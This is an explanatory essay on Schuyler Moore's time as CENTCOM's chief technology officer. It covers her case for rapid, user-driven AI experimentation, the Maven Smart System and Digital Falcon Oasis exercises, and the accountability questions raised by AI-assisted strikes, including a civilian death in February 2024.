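# Schuyler Moore's Case for Rapid AI Experimentation at US Central Command

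## Schuyler Moore's role at US Central Command

Schuyler Moore was the first chief technology officer (CTO) of United States Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that runs American military operations in the Middle East and Central Asia. She held the post from October 2022 until late 2024. During that time, the command moved much of its targeting work from phone calls and emailed PDFs to shared software, some of which used artificial intelligence. Moore spent a good part of her tenure explaining in public why a military headquarters should work this way.

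Moore argues that much of the technology the military needs already exists, so the military should quickly give it to the people who will use it and let them find its flaws while mistakes still do little harm. In a December 2022 briefing at the Pentagon, transcribed in CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Chief Technology Officer Schuyler Moore and Innovation Oasis Winner* (2022), she summed up the job as getting "the best tech available into the hands of the people who need it". She illustrated the point with a story from her previous post, at a Navy unit that tests unmanned boats. The team was about to take a new piece of equipment off the pier for the first time when the director of operations asked the engineers, "this is waterproof, right?" The engineers said nothing. Moore thought the military should discover such problems in exercises, where they do no harm, because they could do a great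 deal in a firefight.

As Moore said, this is ordinary practice in commercial software, where a company would not release a product that no user had tried. The advice needs explaining because it came from a headquarters that normally leaves buying technology to others.

### Commands and services

American law separates the people who prepare forces from the people who fight with them. The Departments of the Army, the Navy (which includes the Marine Corps) and the Air Force (which includes the Space Force) organize, train and equip units, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Eleven combatant commands use those units. Seven cover regions, and four cover functions such as transport or cyber operations. CENTCOM's region includes most of the Middle East, Egypt, Central Asia and part of the Indian Ocean. Orders go from the president to the secretary of defense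 to the combatant commander, bypassing the service chiefs.

Congress settled this arrangement in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, after a run of troubled operations that included the failed hostage rescue in Iran, the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut and the invasion of Grenada. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), many observers blamed confusion over whether the services or the commands were in charge.

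A commander who faces a threat does not usually buy the equipment to meet it. The command says what it needs, and a military service turns that need into a program with a budget, training and spare parts. This makes sense because the same Army division may deploy to the Middle East one year and to Europe another, and somebody has to keep its equipment working for decades. But the process is slow. Alex Miller, CTO for the Army's chief of staff, complained at a September 2024 think-tank event with Moore that the Pentagon fixes its budget lines five years ahead and then "we pretend that we're really good at guessing" (CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024).

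The services had the engineers, laboratories and long-term money, so a regional headquarters had no obvious use for a CTO. Gregory Allen, who moderated the event and had earlier worked on AI at the Defense Department, said that if someone had suggested three years earlier that a command should help update AI models, he would have replied, "Combatant commands don't do technology." The title was also new to much of the Pentagon, and Allen doubted that anyone in the department had held it in the 1990s.

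Moore wanted users and technologists to work closely together, as they had long done in special operations. Jim Geurts, a former acquisition executive of US Special Operations Command, made the comparison about four months into her job, when he interviewed her on Building the Base, a podcast about the defense industry. CENTCOM had to build that working relationship from a headquarters staff.

### The job as Moore described it

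At the CSIS event, Moore described her role as CTO. She advised the commander on which technologies to bring in, which to at least try, and where to invest. She also helped teams that were already doing good work, which she called putting "jetpacks" on them. She tried new tools and procedures before the rest of the command did, to find problems, and called this pathfinding. She said that neither she nor her team was the user, and she aimed to eventually hand each tool over to the people who would own it.

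Sergeant Mickey Reeve, who sat beside Moore at the December 2022 briefing, was one of the people she helped. Reeve, a Massachusetts National Guardsman posted to an air base in Saudi Arabia, had spent his spare time writing a program that let troops practice defending a base against any type of drone. He started before he had heard of Innovation Oasis, the command's competition for ideas from the ranks, which he won in October. Moore did not design any of the program, but she connected Reeve with the Army Software Factory, a unit of military programmers, and set a goal of a finished product within 90 days. At that point CENTCOM could not offer Reeve cash, only a place at a school of his choice, a hearing for his idea, and people to build it.

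Pathfinding often involved questions of law and contracts. Asked whether CENTCOM had received new legal powers for its experiments, Moore said it mostly had not needed them. She described repeatedly finding that something people thought was prohibited had just never been tried. For instance, her old unit had worked out how a command might lease equipment rather than buy it.

Moore's role could also mean looking for suppliers in unusual places. On Building the Base, she described a search for drones that could stay in the air for a long time and equipment to monitor the sea. A tuna-fishing company had both but had not realized the Navy might want them. Moore saw similar openings in farming, which also has to monitor large empty areas, and in mining, which also has to cope with poor communications. She said some military technology is too specialized or too sensitive to leave to private industry.

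The handover is the hardest part of this job because staff at a headquarters can like a tool and still have no long-term budget for it. People in defense call the gap between a successful demonstration and a funded program the "valley of death". Moore said she had heard about it endlessly in her Washington jobs without seeing what was missing. At CENTCOM, she came to think it was demand from operators, the service members who use a tool in military work, as opposed to the engineers who build it. In her view, operators who find a tool helpful will press for it with the officials who write requirements and buy equipment, and those officials will listen to them, whereas a small company would run out of money waiting. This is plausible, but it was an early impression when she offered it, and the services still make the final decision because operators can only ask.

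Moore limited the CTO's office to projects it could deliver within about 12 months, or 24 in exceptional cases. This kept it out of the way of the J-8, the CENTCOM staff directorate already responsible for resources and for science and technology. The projects were mostly software, but some hardware, such as the unmanned boats, qualified because a commercial version was already for sale. By comparison, the Army's technology portfolio includes research that may take 10 or 15 years to produce results.

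Moore was talking about technology that nearly works already, so her argument offers little guidance on how to develop a new missile or ship.

### Before and after CENTCOM

Moore came to technology from policy. She studied political science at Harvard and security studies at Georgetown, and as an analyst at a consulting firm she managed a model of the defense budget that tracked more than 2,000 procurement and research programs, according to NDIA's *Schuyler Moore* (2023), a career summary for a defense-industry symposium. From February 2019 to January 2021 she was on the staff of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the secretary of defense. She led projects, including the board's report on 5G networks, and became its director of science and technology. She then worked for the House Armed Services Committee for just over a year and wrote legislation to help the military adopt AI,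 according to Potomac Officers Club's *Schuyler Moore*.

In March 2022 she became chief strategy officer of the Navy's Task Force 59. A second speaker biography, also titled *Schuyler Moore* (Potomac Officers Club), credits her with finding more than $20 million for the unit and developing its model for quickly choosing, testing and deploying robots and AI tools. Speaker biographies tend to be generous, and Moore was there for only about seven months, so this may overstate her role. Still, her experience there helps explain her next job. CENTCOM hired her on October 4, 2022, and its announcement, *U.S. Central Command Hires Chief Technology Officer* (2022), gave her the lead on innovation across its headquarters and subordinate units.

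Moore had also been an intelligence officer in the Navy Reserve since February 2021. ExecutiveGov's *CENTCOM CTO Schuyler Moore Stepping Down* reported her departure in November 2024 and cited her farewell LinkedIn post, which listed the digital exercises, hackathons, competitions, and AI and counter-drone trials her team had run. On February 28, 2025, CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Announces New Chief Technology Officer* said she had left because the Navy mobilized her for service overseas. Her successor was Joy Shanaberger, a former Pentagon adviser who had founded an automation company.

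Moore appears to have made no public statement about CENTCOM's experiments in 2025 or 2026. She made the case for her own program while serving as an official, and she has not said how she thinks the 2026 war with Iran bears on that case.

### What was Moore's and what was the command's

CENTCOM's publicity tended to put Moore at the center. *CENTCAST Episode 11* (2023), a podcast page, describes a headquarters "revolutionizing its processes and operations" with AI, robotics and cloud computing, and oversimplifies by saying that Moore "is leading those efforts".

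General Michael Erik Kurilla, the commander who hired Moore, had already made innovation one of his three themes, along with people and partners. In September 2024, Moore and her counterparts from the Army and Navy told DefenseScoop's Brandi Vincent, for *What's next for Centcom's Digital Falcon Oasis experiment series*, that the command's experiments would not have come so far without his pressure from the top. Moore called him "in many ways, the power user" of the new software. His support probably mattered more than anything a CTO could do, because staff officers have a strong reason to learn a tool that their general uses, and a civilian adviser cannot order them to learn it.

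Moore saw that this was also a weakness, because commanders rotate. She told DefenseScoop that she never wanted the exercises to become "a cult of personality", and that the command was adding them to its formal schedule so they would continue without her. When her successor arrived, Kurilla said Moore had "supercharged and mainstreamed innovation" at the command, though such praise is routine in press releases about departing staff.

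Kurilla also had other technologists besides Schuyler Moore. In CENTCOM's announcement introducing Dr. Foster, a data specialist, Kurilla listed him alongside Schuyler Moore and Dr. Andrew Moore, Kurilla's adviser on AI, robotics, cloud computing and data analytics.

Three experimental task forces sat in the Army, Navy and Air Force headquarters that work under CENTCOM, known as its service components. Moore promoted and drew on the task forces, but each had its own commanders.

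- Task Force 59, the Navy's, belonged to Fifth Fleet and led exercises in Bahrain. Moore compared a lone destroyer watching the Red Sea to one police car for all of California. The task force's remedy was to put out large numbers of cheap unmanned sensors and use AI to sort what they saw. One program would label a vessel in a photograph as, say, a fishing boat. Another would flag it if it was somewhere people do not fish, and the Navy could then send a destroyer to look.
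- Task Force 99 was the Air Force's equivalent, under Ninth Air Force.
- Task Force 39, the Army's, belonged to Third Army. It took up Reeve's training program and joined Red Sands, a series of counter-drone trials that moved around the region.

Officers from partner countries sat with all three and learned the technology alongside the Americans. Moore thought this was one of the best arguments for cheap equipment, because many allies that can't buy a $3 billion destroyer can afford an unmanned boat or a software account.

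Digital Falcon Oasis is the work that can most plausibly be credited to Moore herself. Her office coordinated this series of software exercises from headquarters in Tampa about every 90 days. The office set the method and the timetable, but outside companies and other parts of the Pentagon supplied much of the software.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The most important of that software came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence. It started with computer vision software, which finds and labels objects in images or video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the platform that Palantir built for the project. The user sees one map that combines drone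 video, satellite images, radar and other reports; CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources of data in 2024. A vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user checks the label, uses time, distance and fuel to compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach the target, and can order the strike and watch its effects from the same screen. CENTCOM used the system but did not run the program. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the vision models, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licenses. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that a May 2024 contract opened the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that it become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own budget line,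 according to a memo that DefenseScoop (2026) obtained. A Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, said that it had more than 100,000 users by that September, about twice as many as in January.

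## Testing software with its users every 90 days

CENTCOM's staff got used to the Maven Smart System by using it in exercises, with engineers nearby who could change it. Moore described the idea at her December 2022 briefing, shortly before the first of these exercises. In the CENTCOM transcript, she complains that exercises are often self-contained events without consistent follow-up. She wanted to treat each one as a sprint, software teams' term for a short period of work with a fixed deadline. The command would try a technology, spend 90 days improving it based on the results, and try it again at the next exercise.

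A one-off demonstration can show that a tool works, but if it doesn't, nobody has to fix it and come back. When officials specify everything a product must do before a contractor builds it, users may first see it years later, when changes are expensive. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's acting CTO, said at the September 2024 CSIS event that a Navy staff office had started replacing 300-page requirements documents with 10-page ones, so that companies could propose solutions officials had not thought of. Under Moore's approach, users can start with even less, because they only need to recognize problems with the software they have, not know in advance what they want.

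### From Scarlet Dragon to Digital Falcon Oasis

The 90-day cycle began before Moore, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, that deploys at short notice, started the exercises in 2020, when Kurilla commanded it. According to Brigadier General John Cogbill, who served at both the corps and Central Command, the corps at first ran AI on wide-area surveillance data to find possible targets, then passed them digitally to a unit that could fire on them (MeriTalk, 2024).

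In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the corps and its contractors developed the Maven Smart System through these exercises. Officers set goals instead of detailed requirements, and engineers had 90 days to meet them before the next exercise tested their work. Each round of testing started with simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets. The contracts let the program hire two companies for the same task and drop companies whose work did not help. At least 21 companies took part.

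Cogbill, who became CENTCOM's deputy director of operations, explained on Building the Base how the method came to CENTCOM with Kurilla. CENTCOM joined Scarlet Dragon as the corps's higher headquarters, which forced CENTCOM's staff to adopt the same software. The joint exercise, Scarlet Dragon Oasis, ran from January 23 to February 3, 2023, with CENTCOM as the main participant, according to DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023).

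In *To prepare for digital warfare, the military must run more digital exercises*, Moore (2023) described a room of more than 400 people watching maps and live feeds while aircraft dropped real munitions on the range. Algorithms searched images for rocket launchers, and operators used targeting tools they had first seen a few weeks earlier. By the end, she wrote, people were mostly discussing data requirements, cloud networks and data-sharing agreements. She called such events "capability sprints" and announced that CENTCOM would run its own series from headquarters. That series became Digital Falcon Oasis. Moore later dated its start to about January 2023, so she seems to have counted Scarlet Dragon Oasis as the first round.

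### How a cycle worked

Before each exercise, Moore went from directorate to directorate at headquarters, asking what the engineers should work on. She told DefenseScoop that staff at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina and in Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain logged in from their usual posts. Ships and aircraft sometimes also took part.

The June 2023 exercise tested whether the command could find, rank, approve and neutralize more than 1,000 threatening targets in 24 hours. Moore, in *'This capability didn't exist 30 days ago'*, wrote that each morning briefing included an "engineering update" on the tools that staff would use that day and the fixes they most wanted. Staff then carried on with a normal military exercise, including a bomber mission that dropped live weapons. After each briefing to senior officers, the director of operations stopped the exercise so that everyone could discuss the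 software they had just used. Developers took notes and asked questions, and users often saw changes within hours. Some complaints turned out to be caused by a policy or procedure rather than the software.

Colonel Garrett Hogan, who directed combat operations at the command's air operations center in Qatar, spoke from a user's perspective on Building the Base in early 2024. His staff grumbled whenever he announced another exercise, so he let them play with the system and try to break it for the first day or two, and assessed their work only on the third and fourth days. He also found that people new to a tool gave the engineers especially useful comments, because they said when a button was not where they expected it.

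In Hogan's best example, his staff wanted to practice matching planes and weapons to targets, but the software showed only real planes then in flight, so they sometimes had to assign an imaginary bombing mission to a Qatar Airways flight. Hogan asked for a way to add simulated aircraft, and by the next morning the engineers had built a crude one. He could enter an F-16 carrying suitable weapons, and the software would warn a user who chose a plane too far from the target. Someone writing a requirements document years in advance would probably not have foreseen this problem, but it was obvious as soon as someone tried to do the job.

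Live data mattered for a similar reason. Moore and Cogbill made the case for it in Defense One's *'Everything you see is live' as CENTCOM shifts to digital tools* (October 2023). They argued that a supply report filled with placeholder numbers cannot help a ground commander decide which base to resupply. They also expected operators to abandon a tool in a crisis if its data was out of date. By then the command had more than 150 live feeds, and an analyst could open the video from a drone over the Persian Gulf in three clicks. The article's title is a slight overstatement, because some of the data was up to 24 hours old and teams with newer tools were still working on their connections.

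In the same article, Moore and Cogbill returned to the question of a thousand threats in a day but gave no result. They wrote only that people at the final briefing might have guessed the answer when nobody handed them a thick binder. Hogan said the second Digital Falcon Oasis had exceeded 1,000 targets a day, though he could not remember the exact number. Staff developed these targets in the system during an exercise, and neither Hogan nor Moore said how many were correct.

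At the end of each day, Moore asked users what they thought. At the CSIS event she recalled, with some delight, a user calling a tool the worst they had ever tried. She would rather learn this immediately than after five years of investment. Users and engineers barely understood each other in the early rounds, but people learned which kinds of comments engineers could act on. By September 2024 nearly every directorate was taking part, and some ran extra exercises of their own because 90 days was too long to wait.

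The military services used the same rounds to check whether their systems could exchange data with CENTCOM's. Much of this was tedious work in which one side sent a file, asked whether the other had received it, and tried again if it hadn't. Miller, the Army CTO, said the first round tested whether the Army's intelligence systems in the region could send data to the software Kurilla used. The second extended the connection to units that might deploy there in an emergency, such as the 82nd Airborne Division. Moore compared the old arrangement to a potluck, where each service could bring whatever it liked, and the new one to building a race car, where the services had to check that their parts fit together before the race.

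### Replacing emailed PDFs and phone calls

Moore started with targeting because it had a limited scope and identifiable users. Staff first notice something that may be a threat, such as a launcher firing into the Red Sea. They gather evidence that it is a valid target, nominate it for approval, and then assign a weapon. More organizations join at each stage, often in different countries, and all of them need the same information.

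Cogbill recalled that the targeting board, the meeting where headquarters approves and ranks proposed targets, used to work from a huge stack of emailed slides. The Maven Smart System replaced the stack with a shared "target workbench". Hogan described watching a rectangle, which he called a puck, move across his screen from stage to stage while analysts in several places added notes to it. When it reached him, he chose an aircraft and a bomb, opened the notes, and briefed the officer who could authorize the strike. Some analysts worked from their home bases in the United States, so the Air Force did not have to send them to Qatar, and they could develop real targets during time they would otherwise have spent on simulated training.

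CENTCOM was carrying out real strikes during this period, and for a while staff ran the new software alongside the old process on the same operations. The test was demanding, with real deadlines and a real enemy, but fairly safe, because staff still had their PDFs and phones if the software failed. CENTCOM moved to the new software when the users said they were ready. It then took up the next problems they raised, such as whether the right munitions were in place, and the software spread from targeting into logistics and planning.

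Moore judged a tool by asking its users whether it had saved them time, made them safer, or made them more effective at their mission, and one yes was enough. She distrusted general performance standards, which she thought were of interest to everyone but too broad to help any particular user. Her favorite evidence was a comment from a member of the targeting staff, who said that passing data from one network to another used to take 50 people four hours and now took one click.

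That is a large saving if the figure is even roughly right. But it applies to copying data between networks, tedious work that nobody needs to do by hand. It does not mean the command could judge a target's lawfulness 50 times as fast or with a fiftieth of the staff.

### Desert Sentry

In 2024 Moore and Foster, the data specialist, applied the same approach to computer vision. CENTCOM depended on models that specialists elsewhere trained, and Moore complained that updates might come only twice a year. DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants 'self-service' computer vision for warfighters* gives their example of why this was too slow. Russian forces had laid car tires across the wings of their bombers, presumably to confuse software looking for the shape of a bomber. An enemy can do this in an afternoon, and if the model's developers take six months to respond, the enemy can then cover the wings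 with something else.

Desert Sentry tested whether intelligence analysts and other operators could adapt a model themselves. The call for proposals, *CENTCOM Desert Sentry* from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), set a goal of making a usable model in seven days or less. An analyst would load images, mark the objects of interest, and let the software train a model on those examples. The software then had to score the model on images held out of training.

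The call named three standard scores. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If a set of images contains 16 trucks and a model marks 10 objects, 8 of which are trucks, its precision is 80 percent, its recall is 50 percent, and its F1 is about 0.62. An analyst needs both precision and recall, because a model can get high precision by marking only the most obvious trucks and missing the rest.

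About 100 companies applied. The command picked five and planned to give their products to five groups of users in October 2024. The companies could not speak to the users during the trial but would get their feedback afterward. Allen, the moderator at the CSIS event, found this odd, since Moore had just spent half an hour praising close contact between users and engineers. Moore answered that having engineers in the room helped when the aim was to improve a targeting tool. In this trial, she wanted to know whether someone at a remote base, with no engineer to call, could make the product work, and an engineer's help would have spoiled the test.

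Moore said that usability would count for more than detection in the grading. She called the idea a hypothesis and added, "Maybe we're wrong." Foster had also warned in June that the command might not fund any of the products. Both expected the specialists' models to remain better for objects the command looks for all the time, and wanted the quick ones to fill urgent gaps.

CENTCOM does not appear to have published the results. In January 2026, Raft announced a Desert Sentry contract won after a five-day contest at CENTCOM "last fall". This suggests the autumn of 2025, so the contest may have been a later round than the one Moore described. ExecutiveBiz's *Raft Wins CDAO OTA for Operator-Controlled AI Mission System* (2026) also linked the contract to Desert Sentry. Raft says that operators quickly built new models with its product, but gives no user grades, accuracy scores or comparison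 with the specialists' models. The contract suggests that the command liked at least one product enough to pay for it. It is still unknown whether the users' own models were any good, although the software had to calculate scores that would help answer this.

### What the evidence covers

The Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, was an unplanned test of the command's software. Moore's team stepped back and watched which tools people used. She told DefenseScoop that use of the targeting tools "literally doubled overnight" and engineers had to rework the computing infrastructure to handle the extra users. Staff rejected other tools as not ready for real operations. On Building the Base, she called the period "the ultimate trial" and said the rejections were useful feedback too. By the following year, she thought "exercise" was the wrong word for Digital Falcon Oasis, because people were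 using the software every day and testing new features during real operations.

This is better evidence than praise at the end of an exercise, because people under pressure had little reason to be polite about software and evidently felt free to drop some of it. But Moore did not give the number of users before or after, or name the tools that failed. The command also had much more targeting work to do, so more staff would have been using whatever system it had. Cogbill said that militias aligned with Iran had attacked American forces more than 160 times since October 7, and that the command had struck back in Iraq, Syria and Yemen within a day or two. The doubling shows that people preferred the new tools to going back to PDFs, but some of it probably reflects the crisis rather than the quality of the software.

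Probasco reports that in Scarlet Dragon, the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the older cell as the most efficient in American military history.

I expect that a difference this large reflects a real gain, even if the comparison is rough. Probasco worked at Georgetown University, outside the military, and her team watched a development exercise and interviewed soldiers and contractors. But the team worked under an agreement with the corps, which supplied data from the system. The published study does not define "performance" or give the underlying numbers, and the two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. The corps was also in an exercise, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war.

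Later events are strong evidence of this speed. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS. CENTCOM had rehearsed for about that many three years earlier.

None of these figures measures accuracy. Users can sometimes judge it themselves. Probasco found that soldiers in the corps switched off algorithms when they saw the results getting worse. In another case, they noticed that changing weather was affecting an algorithm and worked with the developers to improve it. This partly supports Moore's faith in users. A soldier can see that the software has drawn a box around the wrong vehicle, but is much less likely to notice a launcher that it missed, or a family inside a building that it labeled correctly.

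Moore's three questions also leave out harm to civilians, who are not among the people she asked. A tool could save its users time, keep them safer and help them hit more targets while leading them to kill more civilians. Faster software might instead reduce civilian deaths if staff use the time they save to check targets. While CENTCOM was running the old and new processes side by side, it could have compared how often each produced a mistaken target, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison.

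## How much failure is acceptable, in trials and in combat

"Fail fast" is a software-industry slogan for trying ideas early and dropping the ones that don't work. It is a convenient label for Moore's approach, though she does not seem to have used the phrase herself. Fanelli, the Navy's acting CTO, used it at the September 2024 CSIS event, saying that "everyone says it's OK to fail fast on these low-risk opportunities". He added that an office making only two attempts a year will probably end up with nothing, so it needs to make 25 or 50.

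Moore wanted to find failures early because she thought they would do little harm then. Fanelli's term "low-risk" matters because the harm depends on what the military is trying out and who is harmed when it goes wrong.

### Why early users might reduce risk

DefenseScoop's *Centcom aims to be Pentagon's AI 'integration testbed'* reports Moore's fullest version of the argument, which she gave at an Intel conference in November 2023. When software developers find a risk in a new product, they sometimes keep users away from it until they have fixed the problem. Moore thought this backfired because "you actually introduce more risk by removing the user".

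Moore starts from the claim that developers are bad at predicting how people will use a product. A tool can therefore pass every test its makers think of and still fail in the field, perhaps because users click on things in a different order or have a slower network. Realistic use exposes these faults. An early failure does little harm, and the developers can still change the design. Developers who keep users out find the same faults later, when they do more harm.

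Moore applied this to AI ethics as well. The Pentagon can demand that a "responsible" model meet a performance standard, but she argued that it can only measure that performance by giving the model to its intended user.

Moore supported the argument with the example of the Mark XIV torpedo in *Right Hands, Right Place* (Defense One, 2023). In the summer of 1943, the submarine USS Tinosa fired 15 of them at a Japanese oil tanker, and all but one failed to explode on target. More than 70 percent of the submarine fleet's Mark XIVs malfunctioned in the first two years of the war. The Navy had tested the torpedo from barges in calm, shallow water, at unrealistically close targets and with few submariners present.

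This is good evidence that unrealistic tests miss faults, but weaker evidence for simply handing equipment to users. American submariners had been at war for about a year and a half by that summer, and had presumably already noticed that their torpedoes did not work. Somebody also has to act on what users find, so Moore's 90-day deadline matters as much to her method as the users do.

Her story about the equipment that nobody had checked was waterproof has a similar problem. A director of operations was the one who asked, which supports Moore's view that operators think of things engineers don't. But while some faults appear only in places like the Persian Gulf, the engineers could have found this one with a better checklist and a simple test in their own laboratory.

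The argument supports testing tools early with users, which the military can do in exercises. It doesn't show that the military should use those tools early in real operations. A commander could follow Moore's advice and still keep new software out of combat until it had survived a year of exercises.

### The boat that Iran towed away

At the December 2022 briefing, Chris Gordon of Air & Space Forces Magazine asked Moore what would happen if an experiment failed against a real threat. According to the CENTCOM transcript, she answered with an example she expected reporters to raise. Task Force 59 had begun with a trial of the Saildrone, an unmanned boat that carries cameras and other sensors. After finding that it could stay at sea for more than 200 days, the team put it into operations and moved it into increasingly difficult conditions. An Iranian warship towed one in the summer of 2022.

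By Moore's account, the United States lost a couple of hundred dollars' worth of cameras, and the boat held no sensitive sensors or data. The team started asking what it would do if a future boat carried something secret, including whether it could wipe the data remotely or put a sensor in a container that would flood and destroy the sensor.

This is a much better example than the waterproofing. No laboratory test would have included an Iranian warship, and it was far better to learn about capture from a boat with cheap cameras than from one with classified equipment. But Moore did not mention that the risk went beyond the price of the cameras. A foreign navy taking an American vessel under tow can start a confrontation, and nobody could have known beforehand that this one would end with only a small repair bill.

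### The limits Moore set

Moore thought some failures were unacceptable. She told Gordon that a company may promise that its boat steers itself, but the team finds out whether it does once the boat is in the water, where it might run into other vessels. So the team begins with heavy oversight and gradually takes "the training wheels off". It also works out what the system costs and whether the contract covers lost parts, and uses this to decide where to send crewed ships. When Gordon asked whether a system on trial would always have a backup, Moore described this gradual process and did not promise one.

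She was more cautious about AI than her job might suggest. In early 2023 she told Building the Base that she was skeptical of companies that offered to detect all suspicious activity on land, at sea and underwater. She preferred a company that could do one thing reliably, such as noticing when a commercial tanker behaved oddly. That November she spoke in the Middle East Institute's *MEI Defense Leadership Series* (2023), and Washington Technology's *AI’s military use is limited by maturity concerns, CENTCOM official says* quoted her as saying that "many AI applications are not very mature". She said CENTCOM used AI for straightforward tasks where it trusted the tool or had a good chance of noticing a mistake. In a conflict, she said, officials would usually put AI aside or use it only in "very, very select contexts".

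Using AI where mistakes are easy to notice is a sensible rule, but it works much better for wrong labels than for objects the software misses. Moore told Building the Base about an algorithm that cut an analyst's review of drone video from eight hours to 45 minutes. Most of the time saved presumably came from video the analyst no longer watched, so nobody would catch what the algorithm missed there.

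The same problem comes up in air defense. At the 2022 briefing, Moore imagined a tool that could dismiss most of the contacts on a crowded radar screen with 90 percent confidence and point to the three or four most dangerous. An operator could easily check those three or four, but the drone that hits the base might be among the contacts the tool dismissed.

Moore was stricter about strikes. In 2022 she said that AI could help filter the contacts, but a human would always make the decision. By September 2024 she was also worried that users might get into the habit of thinking "this runs and I don't have to be involved". She told the CSIS audience that users must check AI's outputs at every step, and stressed that she meant "must" and not "should".

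Miller, the Army's CTO, raised the opposite worry at the same event, that one really bad answer can make people abandon a system for good because they don't want to spend time double-checking it. Moore's feedback sessions should be good at finding this distrust, since people who hate a tool say so. They are much worse at finding people who trust a tool too much, because a targeting officer who has stopped checking the software will truthfully report that it saves a lot of time.

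### The strikes of February 2, 2024

On January 28, 2024, an attack on a base in Jordan killed three American service members. The United States blamed Iran-backed militias, and on February 2 its aircraft struck seven facilities in Iraq and Syria. Later that month, Moore told Bloomberg, in *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, that computer vision had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 air strikes on February 2. It had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. Bloomberg called Moore's comments the strongest confirmation yet that the American military used AI to identify targets before hitting them.

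Moore said that CENTCOM had tried the algorithms in exercises for a year and moved them into operations after October 7, 2023, in "a pretty seamless shift". This seems inconsistent with her statement in November that officials mostly put AI aside in conflicts. Both can be true if computer vision was one of the select exceptions, but that exception included helping to choose what to bomb, where a mistake can do far more harm than the loss of a few cameras.

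Moore said the software looked for possible targets, and people verified them and decided whether to attack. "Every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end," she said. She added that staff took the risk of error seriously and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off".

Moore also told Bloomberg about a trial that had gone badly. In exercises in late 2023, CENTCOM tried software that recommended the order in which to attack targets and the best weapon for each. It "frequently fell short" of humans. Moore did not say how often or in what way, but her method worked here as she said it would. In an exercise, where no lives depended on the result, staff compared the tool's advice with their own judgment and found it worse.

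By 2026 similar features were on public display. CSIS describes a recommendation algorithm in the Maven Smart System that can propose and rank the aircraft or weapons available for a strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the system gained further abilities after the addition of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in late 2024. It could list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and draw up new lists from damage reports within minutes. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and turned to other suppliers.)

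AI improved so much between 2023 and 2026 that the old result is a poor guide to the quality of the rankings now. They may well be better than a tired planner's. But the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new comparison with human planners, so outsiders can't tell whether the software would pass the test that its predecessor failed.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The Pentagon accepts that the February 2 strikes killed a civilian. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, worked with The Independent to identify him. Its report, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (March 2026), names him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi who was studying construction. His brother Anmar told Airwars that the strike hit a parked car a few meters from where Abdul-Rahman was standing. In January 2025, the Pentagon sent the family a letter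 of condolence that did not explain how he died. The family says it received no compensation from the US military.

The investigators asked whether AI was the source of the error. A CENTCOM spokesperson replied that after an internal investigation there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 that Moore had described. (Bloomberg counts 85 strikes, while Airwars counts 85 targets.)

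Airwars thought the two replies seemed to contradict each other. Both could be true if the command kept no record of which strikes involved AI, because an investigator could then read the whole file and find no mention of it. But "no indication" would then be very weak evidence that AI was not involved. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, says they have not covered the technology used to choose targets.

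None of this shows that AI caused al-Rawi's death. The software may have had nothing to do with that car. It may have correctly identified a military target, and the people planning the strike may have missed a student standing nearby. Or it may have mislabeled something, and the people checking it may have missed the mistake. If the model was wrong, engineers should retrain it, but a model that is better at recognizing rocket launchers won't help if the planners overlooked a bystander.

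This is a serious problem for Moore's argument, even if no AI was involved. She argued that failures were acceptable because the command would learn from them. The team knew what had gone wrong and what to work on after Iran towed the Saildrone, but after al-Rawi's death the command could not say whether the tool it had spent a year testing had played any part. Keeping a record would presumably not have been difficult, since the Maven Smart System already carried notes on each target from one stage of approval to the next. Those notes needed to include whether a model had first flagged the target and who had checked it.

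### Who bears the risk

In 2022 Moore told reporters that her experiments would not bring "risk that the department can't accept". The Defense Department is the right body to decide whether to risk its own boats. But when a tool helps select bombing targets, much of the risk falls on people like al-Rawi, who had no say in the experiment.

Moore's defenders could fairly answer that this is true of any air strike. Militaries also killed civilians when they chose targets with phone calls and PDFs, and if the new software makes fewer mistakes, more people will die if it is kept out of combat. That would be a strong argument if someone had shown that the software does make fewer mistakes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied early American use of AI targeting in Somalia, outside CENTCOM's region, and found that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced. The rise doesn't prove that AI was to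 blame, since the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed, but the study found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm.

CENTCOM could settle the question by comparing civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without AI, but only if it knows which strikes used AI. Its missing records therefore hurt Moore's case at least as much as her critics'.

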